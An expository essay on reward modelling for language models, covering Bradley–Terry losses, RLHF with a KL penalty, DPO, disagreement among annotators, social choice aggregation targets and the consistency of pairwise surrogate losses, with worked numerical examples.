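# Whether pairwise preference losses recover a population's utilities, and what calibration means for reward models

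## How comparisons become a reward score

Reward modelling turns human judgments into a number that a training procedure can maximise. A developer shows a person two answers to the same prompt, records which one the person prefers, and repeats this thousands of times with many people. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a single score, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The developer uses these scores to train a language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

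*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied it at OpenAI to produce InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, but Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026), still writes that developers do most preference tuning with pairwise reward models. The people who make the comparisons do not all want the same thing, but each answer gets only one score. What that score measures, and for whom, depends on the statistics of the fitting procedure as much as on the people.

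### The comparison record

Each record contains a prompt x, the response a person chose, and the response they rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) writes this as (x, y_w, y_l), with w for the winner and l for the loser. The record doesn't include who made the choice, how strongly they felt about it, or whether either response was any good.

Developers often collect more information about preferences than they keep. Christiano and colleagues let people call a pair equally good, which they stored as half a vote for each side, and they discarded pairs that people could not compare. Some teams offer an eight-grade scale, from one response being far better to the other being far better, though Lambert notes that they still reduce the answer to a binary signal before training. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank four to nine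 responses to a prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The loss function treats each of those pairs separately, although they all come from one person's ranking.

One reason to collect comparisons rather than marks out of ten is that people find it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, as Christiano and colleagues found. They also tried replacing the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip and training the network to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, but neither method won consistently on the Atari games. This experiment gives only limited support for comparisons, because a program supplied both kinds of label. It shows that a network has trouble predicting rewards whose scale varies widely, but it did not test human ratings.

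The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons also fit directly into existing probability models of choice. It warns against treating comparisons as ground truth, because people judge under instructions and time pressure, and a labeler may reward a confident but wrong answer.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the chance that a person prefers response a to response b at

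P(a over b) = σ(β · [r(a) − r(b)]), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(a) is the score of a, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor β sets how strongly the gap in scores affects choices. At β = 0 people choose each option half the time, and as β grows, even a small gap means they almost always choose the higher-scoring option. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

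Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the size of the gap, because the formula contains only their product. Reward-model training therefore sets β to 1, so the scores are in units of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a is preferred divided by the chance that b is preferred.

Suppose a scores 1 point above b. The model then predicts that a person will prefer a with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73 percent. Training compares such predictions with the recorded choices using the logistic loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chooses a, and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the person chooses b.

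| Score gap, a minus b | Predicted chance of a | Loss if the person picks a | Loss if the person picks b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Now suppose 73 percent of a large population prefers a to b. The average loss per comparison is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.86 at a gap of 3. The loss at a gap of 1 is the lowest possible. For this single pair, training with unlimited data therefore finds the gap whose predicted probability equals the win rate, which is the share of comparisons across the population in which people prefer a to b. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

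The scores usually come from a language model with one extra layer, which takes the network's internal state at the end of the response and outputs a single number. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared with only one other response, once, so its score depends mostly on what the network has learned from other responses with similar features.

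The formula uses only differences between scores, so their absolute level is arbitrary. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same 73 percent probability, and the same loss, as scores of 102 and 101. The constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt, since each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions which differ only by a function of the prompt give the same preference probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their scores so that demonstrations written by labelers averaged zero. A score of 4 for an answer about tax and a score of 1 for a poem do not make the tax answer the better one, because the data contain no comparisons between answers to different prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its predictions on fresh pairs, its calibration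 and its downstream effects, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use is selection: a language model writes several answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. RLHF in the narrower sense adjusts the language model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Unchecked, this drifts towards text that exploits the reward model's errors, and developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. They maximise

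average score − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the language model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The weight λ sets the price of departure. (Both InstructGPT's developers and Rafailov and colleagues write this weight as β; it has nothing to do with the β of the Bradley–Terry model.)

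This problem has an exact solution. The best π gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(answer) · exp(score / λ).

If the starting model finds answers a and b equally likely, and a again scores 1 point higher, then at λ = 1 the trained model writes answer a 73 percent of the time, the same as the win rate. At λ = 0.5 the figure is 88 percent, and at λ = 0.1 it is 99.995 percent. A weak penalty thus turns a 73 to 27 split among people into nearly unanimous output. With no penalty, the model gives only the top-scoring answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) discusses this limit as preference collapse, in which minority preferences vanish from the output. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt still doesn't change the output probabilities, because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor.

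Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution around and express the score through the language model:

score = λ · ln(π/π₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

In a difference between two scores for one prompt, the last term cancels. They put what remains into the logistic loss and train the language model on the comparisons directly:

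loss = −ln σ(λ · ln[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − λ · ln[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)]).

The language model's implicit score is λ · ln(π/π₀). *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model* proves that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every set of preferences that an explicit Bradley–Terry reward could. DPO therefore makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, and results about the limit of the reward model's fit also apply to the implicit score, provided the language model is flexible enough to reach that limit.

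### Disagreement between people

Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. One answer says in two sentences to boil it with vinegar and water, then rinse. Another takes a page and covers the chemistry, the quantities and what not to do. A person standing at the sink wants the short answer, while a person who has never descaled a kettle may want the long one, and neither is mistaken. A utility is a number for how good a response is for one person, and heterogeneity means real differences of this kind between people's utilities.

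Suppose 73 of every 100 people pick the short answer over the long one. Everybody might have the same mild preference for short answers and pick this one 73 percent of the time, with slips and moods accounting for the rest. Or 73 people might always pick the short answer and 27 always pick the long one. If each person judges the pair once, both populations produce the same records, and the fitted reward gap is 1 in both cases.

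A developer who pools the records and fits one score treats them as if everyone shared the same underlying preferences. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has one fixed utility, and that an annotator perceives that utility plus a personal deviation, which they call a bias, and picks whichever response comes out higher. The difference between the two deviations follows a standard logistic distribution and is drawn independently for every pair. The Bradley–Terry formula follows from these assumptions. Under them, people differ only by random amounts around a common value, with the same spread on every question. The model cannot represent one person's consistent preference for brevity across prompts, or a question that splits the public into two camps. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time.

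Some disagreement is surely noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes answer without having a preference, so a developer who treated every disagreement as a clash of values would also be wrong. But *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that attributes disagreement to ambiguous text or differing values. It cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about language models vary with the person and the context.

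An agreement rate alone can't show why labelers disagree. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, which could mean that they shared preferences but labeled carelessly, or that they labeled carefully but had different preferences. (The match with the 73 percent above is a coincidence. On a pair with that win rate, two people picked at random would agree only 61 percent of the time.) Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on comparisons from four-fifths of their labelers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4 to 69.6 percent, which suggests that these labelers had similar preferences. But there were only about 40 of them, all contractors, and the developers had selected them partly for agreement with the researchers. To save money, the developers also had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor, so the data seldom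 recorded the disagreements that existed.

### Three questions about convergence

The claim that preference learning "converges" can mean that the estimates settle as data accumulate, that they settle on scores that minimise the error one cares about, or that the data determine the desired quantity. Showing that one of these is true does not establish the others.

Whether the estimated scores converge depends on the number of comparisons and on which responses were preferred to which. For a fixed, finite set of responses, *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition that the comparison graph must be strongly connected, which means that a chain of responses, each preferred to the next at least once, leads from any response to any other. Without such chains, the gaps between scores can grow without limit. If people chose a over b in every comparison, a score gap of 5 gives a loss of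 0.007, and a larger gap always gives a lower loss, so no finite gap is best. For neural reward models, Sun and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, if the true score is a smooth enough function of a known numerical representation of the text and training gets close enough to the lowest attainable loss.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) observe in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that most results of this type assume true scores exist. They drop the assumption and show that the fit still has a target, the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the actual win rates under a particular measure of distance. The scores that minimise the expected loss with unlimited data are the population optimum, and actual reward models can differ noticeably from it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found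 that reward models give similar score gaps to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they largely agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. A fit that matched an even split would put the gap near zero, so the finding is more about real networks and finite data than about the population optimum.

A settled estimate can still be unsuitable for its intended use. The logistic loss is convenient to minimise, but a low loss is not the end goal. A developer who keeps the best of sixteen drafts needs only the order of the scores to be right. Sun and colleagues take correct ordering as the general goal, and argue that any increasing transformation of the true reward will serve. This is true for selection, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every gap has the same effect on the trained model as halving λ, and a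 transformation that stretches some gaps more than others changes which answers the model favours and by how much.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough comparisons would determine it. *ResponseRank* uses the term for the scores in a Bradley–Terry model that it assumes is true, where connected comparisons determine the scores up to a constant. That guarantee does not extend to people's own utilities. Raheja and Pochhi report a result that pairwise choices from heterogeneous annotators do not identify how preferences are distributed among them. They describe this as a limit on finite data, but the kettle example shows that unlimited data would not help if each person judges only one pair, because a population with shared preferences and one divided into two groups produce the same win rate. The 27 people who want the page may lose a little or a great deal from the short answer.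 If they lose enough, the long answer has the higher average utility, the mean over everyone, but the recorded comparisons would be the same.

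## What a population-level utility could be

A reward model gives each answer one score, but people who disagree have no single utility for that score to match. Someone has to decide which combination of their utilities, or of their choices, the score should represent. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, has several ways to combine them, which can rank the same answers differently even if we know everyone's preferences exactly.

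### Four targets and one example

For a fixed prompt and a finite set of responses, uᵢ(a) is person i's utility for response a. The average utility of a is the mean of uᵢ(a) over the population. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) calls this utilitarian welfare and treats it as a standard goal.

Pairwise majority uses only win rates. A response beats another if its win rate against it is above one half, and a response that beats every rival is the Condorcet winner. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If a third of people rank a above b above c, a third rank b above c above a, and a third rank c above a above b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. The Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, still applies. Halpern and colleagues point out that reward models follow this rule when developers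 replace the labels on each pair with the majority vote before fitting, as many do.

The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against the responses it is compared with, so it depends on which other responses are in the set and how often each one appears. This target is the closest to current practice, because logistic training with unlimited data ranks responses by their Borda scores, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

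Proportional representation assigns each response a share of the language model's output instead of a rank. That share should roughly match the proportion of people who like the response best. In the pure form, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, a program picks one person at random and returns that person's favourite response.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which these targets differ. Three equally common types of reader want a summary. Type A strongly favours a long one, type B strongly favours a short one, and type C slightly prefers medium length. Suppose for now that everyone always picks the summary they value more, and that type C splits evenly between short and long.

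| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rivals beaten by majority | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Borda score | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Share who like it best | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Average utility ranks medium last, but medium is the Condorcet winner and has the highest Borda score, because two of the three types prefer it to short and two of the three prefer it to long. Random dictatorship selects each length a third of the time.

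The result for medium is fragile if people choose noisily. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, type B picks short over medium 95 percent of the time, while types A and C each pick medium only 73 percent of the time, so medium wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons with either rival. At β = 0.5, with everyone's utilities unchanged, medium wins 47.6 percent, and short and long overtake it on Borda score too. A majority or Borda target that a developer computes from recorded choices therefore depends partly on how noisily people choose.

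Average utility and the Borda score can also disagree on real opinion data. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, while the third of the four answers had the highest Borda score, though it was no group's first choice. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they selected the question and inferred the utilities from how often each group gave each answer, using an assumed model of choice. Still, it shows that the two measures can disagree when utilities are less lopsided than the invented ones in the summary example.

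### The argument for a weighted sum

Shirali and colleagues ask which ways of combining rewards (their word for utilities) into a population-level target give a definite answer when comparisons are the only evidence about those rewards. They conclude in Proposition 3.1 that the combination must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant.

The argument assumes that the aggregate score of a response is a function f of only the types' rewards for that response. Since choices depend only on differences in rewards, one can add a separate constant to each type's rewards without contradicting even perfect data. The argument therefore requires a well-defined aggregate to rank the responses in the same order whichever constants one picks. Two further technical conditions are that there are enough responses for rewards to take any value in an interval, and that f is continuous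 or monotone.

Write r₁ and r₂ for the lists of all types' rewards at two responses, and c for a list of constants, one per type. The proof turns the requirement into

f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁),

so that the gap between two aggregate scores depends only on the differences in rewards. Choosing c = −r₁ shows that ψ(r) = f(r) − f(0). Substituting this back gives ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ), which is Cauchy's functional equation. Its only continuous solutions are linear, and f is therefore affine.

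The result excludes some popular ideas of fairness. Maximin ranks responses by the utility of the worst-off type, and on the summaries it picks medium, where every type's utility is at least 1. If we add 10 to all of type B's and type C's utilities, type A becomes the worst-off type at every length, and maximin switches to long, type A's favourite. Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, also switches from medium to long. Adding 10 changes neither the comparisons nor the order of the average utilities.

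The proof needs a stronger assumption than the proposition states. Keeping responses in the same order for every c does not force the gaps between them to stay the same. For example, the cube of the average ranks responses as the average does, whatever constants one adds, but it isn't affine. For a continuous f, the ordering requirement shows only that f is an increasing transformation of a weighted sum. Shirali and colleagues also state a stronger aim, that every reward consistent with the data should lead to the same optimal policy. Training with a KL penalty depends on the gaps as well as the order, so this version does justify the equation above.

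Even then, the argument does not single out equal weights. An affine rule could count type A twice, or count it negatively. Shirali and colleagues choose the average on the grounds that unequal weights would need a strong justification. This is a moral premise, though a widely shared one. Their proof also assumes that the data record each type's choices separately. The same paper shows that nobody can, in general, learn the average from pooled, anonymous records. The proposition therefore establishes what form a well-defined target must take, but not whether a developer can estimate it.

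The proposition depends mostly on its opening assumption, that a response's aggregate score uses only the rewards for that response. The Borda score violates this assumption. Win rates depend on differences between rewards, so adding constants does not change Borda scores, and they pass the test that maximin fails. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the proposition does not apply to Borda for this reason.

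They defend the assumption by showing what happens without it. Suppose two equally common types value response a at 6 and 3, and response b at 1 and 9. Both the average and the Borda score favour b. Adding a third response that both types value at 2 doesn't change the averages of a and b, but their Borda scores become 0.62 and 0.55, so the Borda score now favours a. It seems odd that a response neither type likes best should reverse the ranking of the other two.

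A defender of Borda can reply that the extra response carries information. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, observes that Borda lets the result depend on how many options a person places between two alternatives, a rough sign of how far apart they are for that person. Someone who cannot measure strength of feeling directly might accept this. But the sign's accuracy depends on which responses are in the set, and that doesn't depend on how strongly people feel.

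### Strong feelings and steady choices

Under Proposition 3.1, each type's utilities can be shifted by a constant but not rescaled, because every type has the same choice curve. Suppose instead that each person i has their own βᵢ and prefers a to b with probability σ(βᵢ · [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)]). Comparisons still reveal only the product of βᵢ and the utility gap, so Bradley–Terry data now measure each person's utility in units of that person's own choice noise.

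*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the arithmetic in an experiment with simulated labels. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in quality. Either change lowers a labeler's accuracy on a pair from 90 percent to 75 percent. From the 75 percent alone, an observer can't tell whether the labeler cares less about the difference or chooses less consistently.

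Averaging such numbers gives extra weight to decisive people. Type C values medium 1 point above short, and at β = 1 picks it 73 percent of the time. Suppose type C instead picks medium 95 percent of the time, both over short and over long. An analyst who assumes β = 1 will record a gap of 3, and medium's average will rise from 1 to 5/3, ahead of short and long. The larger gap could mean that type C cares three times as much as the table says, or that it cares exactly that much but chooses more consistently, with a β of 3. In the second case, the ranking has changed for no reason to do with anyone's welfare. A person who always makes the same choice gets an infinite gap, however mild the preference. Tiredness has the opposite effect, since *Aggregation* warns that labels may get worse over a long session, and noisier choices shrink a labeler's recorded utilities.

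The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* classifies ways of aggregating utilities by the comparisons between people they require. Ranking options by total or average utility requires a common unit, so that one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss, but each person may have a different zero. Maximin ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person, so it requires comparable levels. If each person has their own unit and zero, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. With three or more options, no rule can then handle every possible set of utilities, always produce a complete and consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair using only the utilities for that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, regard richer information about welfare as the most promising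 way to avoid this impossibility.

Reward modelling usually assumes a common unit of utility across people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) is typical in giving annotators separate utilities but the same noise level. With a shared noise parameter β, picking the same side 88 percent of the time implies a preference twice as strong as picking it 73 percent of the time. This may be a fair approximation for labelers with similar training doing similar work. But if a tax lawyer and a teenager compared answers about tax, the lawyer's expertise would make her choices more consistent, and that consistency would be counted as stronger feeling.

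Another reply is to put everyone on the same scale, with 0 for a person's worst response and 1 for the best. (The theorems that Halpern and colleagues survey only require each utility to lie between 0 and 1.) This removes the advantage of decisive people by assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake. It reverses the result for the summaries, because type C's mild preference now counts as much as type A's strong one. Medium leads with an average of 0.5, against 0.33 for short and long. But the scale also depends on the set of responses. If we add a fourth summary that types A and B value at 0 and type C at −9, type C's scores for short and long rise to 0.9. Short and long then average 0.63, and medium falls behind both again. Rescaling each person's utilities therefore brings back the dependence on unwanted alternatives that counted against Borda.

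Measurements other than the choices themselves, such as response times, could in principle settle the unit of utility. *ResponseRank* reviews reasons to read a quick choice as a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, and it gets there sooner when the difference in utility is larger. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this model to recover an average preference from anonymous labelers. The method replaces one assumption that people are alike with another, that they all stop at the same threshold. A cautious person who thinks hard about every pair would therefore look nearly indifferent.

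How much this matters depends on what "utility" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons between people are harder to justify if welfare is a private feeling than if it is an objective good, such as having the information one needs. For example, a developer could check whether a summary left out something the reader needed, even without knowing how strongly the reader felt about length.

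### Majorities and compromises

Counting votes avoids comparing units of utility between people. Each person counts once, however strong their preference, and choosing more consistently gives no one extra influence, as long as everyone's choices are consistent enough to show which option they prefer.

Majorities also have a natural meaning in the summary example, where lengths run along a single scale and each type likes a summary less the further it is from that type's favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the economist Duncan Black's theorem that, in such cases, majority preferences among an odd number of people contain no cycles and the median person's favourite is the Condorcet winner. Medium wins because it is the median reader's choice. When cycles occur, some researchers propose using a maximal lottery, a randomised choice of response that the population likes,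 on average, at least as much as any other such choice. It puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise spreads it over the responses in the cycle. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this target without first fitting a score.

Borda's supporters value broad acceptance. As Halpern and colleagues describe their case, Borda favours a compromise that no group strongly objects to over a response with a narrower majority behind it, and it marks down polarising answers. They also report the classic complaint that Borda rewards blandness. Medium summaries illustrate both views, since one can see them as common ground between types A and B or as giving two thirds of the readers something they hardly want.

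Ignoring the intensity of preferences is a serious fault when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while the students who need the grant to afford college lose a great deal. Maximizing average utility would protect those students, if someone could measure it.

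### Proportional representation

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to any method that always outputs the same winning response. Suppose 50.1 percent of people prefer one answer and 49.9 percent prefer the other. Without a KL penalty, both the Borda winner and the maximal lottery give the first answer every time, and a tiny shift in opinion would make them give the second every time. They want each response to appear at least in rough proportion to the share of people who rank it first.

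Random dictatorship would do this exactly, but win rates don't contain enough information to implement it. In a second population, two thirds of people like medium best and one third like it least, and each group is split evenly over whether short or long is better. Medium wins two thirds of its comparisons with each rival, and short and long tie, just as with the three types. But first choices are now 2/3 for medium and 1/6 each for short and long, instead of equal thirds.

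Kim and colleagues instead use an upper limit on each response's share of first choices. Anyone who ranks a response first will choose it in every comparison, so that share can't exceed the response's lowest win rate against any rival. Their rule gives each response a probability proportional to its limit. The limits here are 2/3 for medium and 1/3 each for short and long, so the rule returns medium half the time and short and long a quarter of the time each. In both populations, every response gets at least three quarters of its share of first choices. A group with 20 percent of the population can never push its favourite above 60 percent of the output, even by misreporting its preferences.

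Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some share of the output and always choose the Condorcet winner, because always choosing the winner leaves nothing for anyone else. They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF chose films that won 78 percent of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, but it gave at least one group's favourite no chance of being chosen. The proportional rule's choices won 60 percent, and the worst-served group's favourite got on average 49 percent of the probability that the group's size would justify. The evidence from language models is more limited. On a standard set of prompts, with GPT-4.1 in place of human judges, the worst-served group got 14 percent of its proportional share under the proportional rule and 13 percent under DPO when groups differed in expertise, and 50 percent and 38 percent when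 they differed in style.

The rule also treats every choice as a sincere and settled ranking. If everyone mildly prefers the short kettle answer and picks it 73 percent of the time, the rule will return the long answer 27 percent of the time, although nobody prefers it. The guarantee covers only first choices. It ensures that type A gets some long summaries, but it doesn't constrain what type A gets the rest of the time.

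### A vote or a measurement

Collecting more data would not resolve the choice between these targets. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both have the same average utility, but the equal one has higher Nash welfare. Two people who knew every utility exactly could still disagree about which response is better. *Aggregation* calls the choice of method a value judgment, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that when labelers differ, the Bradley–Terry formula is itself an assumption about social choice. The survey adds that DPO, which drops the explicit reward model, still lacks a theory of whose preferences count.

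Much of the disagreement is about whether to treat comparisons as votes or as measurements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible to ignore the intensity of preferences in voting, but richer information may be justified when a planner is assessing welfare. If labelers are voters, they should have equal influence, which favors majority or proportional rules. But voting also requires a fair electorate, and the roughly 40 contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT were not one. If the comparisons are instead used to measure what would be good for users, intensity matters and average utility is the natural target, though it requires defending some common unit for comparing people's utilities.

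Mathematical results still limit the choice. No rule can both give proportional shares and always pick the Condorcet winner. A developer who collects only one anonymous comparison from each person also can't implement random dictatorship or maximin, or, in general, recover exact average utility.

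## When a pairwise loss is consistent

Choosing a target doesn't ensure that training will reach it. Suppose a developer wants a reward model to put as few pairs as possible in the wrong order. The number of misordered pairs changes only when two scores cross, so a small adjustment to the network usually leaves it unchanged and doesn't show how to reduce it. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function such as the logistic loss, and hope that the number of misordered pairs falls too.

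A surrogate loss is Fisher consistent for a target error if, for every possible population, minimizing the expected surrogate loss also minimizes the target error. The classical definition assumes unlimited data and a model that can assign any score to any response.

### One pair

Suppose people prefer response a to response b in a share η of comparisons, and let t be the score of a minus the score of b. A pairwise loss charges φ(t) when a person picks a and φ(−t) when a person picks b. The expected loss is

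C(t) = η · φ(t) + (1 − η) · φ(−t).

For the logistic loss, φ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)) and the slope of C is σ(t) − η. The slope is zero when σ(t) = η, so the best gap is the log-odds of the win rate, ln[η/(1 − η)].

For the exponential loss, φ(t) = e^(−t), the expected loss has slope −η · e^(−t) + (1 − η) · e^t. Setting this slope to zero gives e^(2t) = η/(1 − η), so the best gap is half the log-odds.

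For the squared loss, φ(t) = (1 − t)², the slope simplifies to 2[t − (2η − 1)], so the best gap is 2η − 1.

The hinge loss, φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t), makes C a straight line between −1 and 1, equal to 1 − (2η − 1) · t. The line slopes down towards the majority's side, and C rises beyond ±1. The best gap is therefore 1 if most people prefer a and −1 if most prefer b. If there is a tie, every gap from −1 to 1 is equally good.

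| Loss | Best gap | η = 55% | η = 73% | η = 95% | Win rate from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln[η/(1 − η)] | 0.20 | 0.99 | 2.94 | σ(t) |
| Exponential | ½ · ln[η/(1 − η)] | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.47 | σ(2t) |
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.90 | (1 + t)/2 |
| Hinge | 1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none, only the majority side |

All four losses put the majority's choice on top, which makes them classification-calibrated. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, cite a test for this property from Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. A convex φ, meaning one whose curve never bends downwards, passes exactly when it has a negative slope and no kink at zero. The test works because the slope of C at zero is (2η − 1) · φ′(0). If most people prefer a, this slope is negative, so C is lowest at a positive gap. The loss max(0, −t), which penalizes only mistakes,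 in proportion to their size, fails the test because it has a kink at zero. With a 73 percent win rate, its expected loss rises in both directions from zero, so the best fit is a tie.

Three of the losses also let us recover η, but each needs its own formula. Reading the squared loss's gap of 0.46 as log-odds, for example, would give a probability of 61 percent instead of 73. Switching from the logistic to the exponential loss halves the gap on a single pair, which weakens the gap's effect on later training with a KL penalty. If everyone prefers a, the logistic and exponential losses have no finite optimum, while the squared loss is minimized at a gap of 1. These results describe the loss functions and don't establish whether a trained network's probabilities match people's actual choices.

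### Three or more responses

With three responses, the gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c, so training cannot always set each gap to its own optimum. Sometimes no scores can even match which response the majority prefers in every pair. In the earlier two-to-one cycle, the scores would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. The logistic optimum for each pair alone is a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, but the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The total loss is lowest when all three responses have the same score.

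A natural error measure for rankings is the pairwise disagreement error, the share of comparisons that contradict the ranking. In the cycle, if people compare each pair equally often, 44 percent of comparisons contradict the order a, b, c and 56 percent contradict the reverse order. Voting theorists call the ranking with the least disagreement the Kemeny ranking.

When the majorities contain no cycles, this ranking is easy to find because they already put the responses in order. When there are cycles, one has to choose which majorities to overrule so that the total loss is smallest. Duchi and colleagues prove that finding the best scores is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. An exhaustive search over 20 responses would have to check about 2.4 × 10^18 rankings.

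This rules out most convenient losses. A computer can minimise most convex functions quickly, to any accuracy. If a convex surrogate were Fisher consistent for pairwise disagreement, minimising it would quickly solve an NP-hard problem, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This argument applies to large sets of responses, since a program can try all 24 orders of four drafts. But *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (Ramaswamy and Agarwal, 2014) reports a direct proof by Calauzènes and colleagues (2012) that no convex loss is consistent for pairwise disagreement when each item gets one score and the items are sorted by score.

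### Failure with low noise

Duchi and colleagues show that convex losses can fail even when the best ranking is obvious, not only when majorities form cycles or nearly tie. The definition of low noise uses a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it beats, weighted by its wins minus its losses against that response. A population is low-noise if, whenever arrows lead from a to b and from b to c, the arrow from a to c weighs at least as much as the other two together. Cycles are then impossible, and indirect evidence always supports the direct comparisons.

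They prove that no loss that adds up a convex function of the score gaps, with weights that depend only on the recorded preferences, is consistent even for low-noise populations. Requiring a larger gap for stronger preferences does not help. An example with 120 comparisons shows how the logistic loss fails:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result | Arrow weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 10 | a wins 6 to 4 | 2 |
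| b against c | 10 | b wins 9 to 1 | 8 |
| a against c | 100 | a wins 60 to 40 | 20 |

The data are low-noise because 20 is more than 2 + 8. The order a, b, c agrees with every majority and contradicts 45 comparisons. But the logistic fit scores b at 0.87, a at 0.49 and c at 0, which puts b first and contradicts 47. The hundred comparisons between a and c keep their scores close, while b's nine wins in ten comparisons with c put its score far above c's. The ten comparisons between a and b are too few to bring b's score below a's.

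The failure here depends on how unevenly people compared the pairs. If they had compared every pair equally often, the logistic loss would rank responses by Borda score, which gives the right order in a low-noise population. In such a population, if a beats b, then a also does at least as well as b against every third response, so a has the higher Borda score. Reward-model data rarely have this balance, since most responses are compared with only one other.

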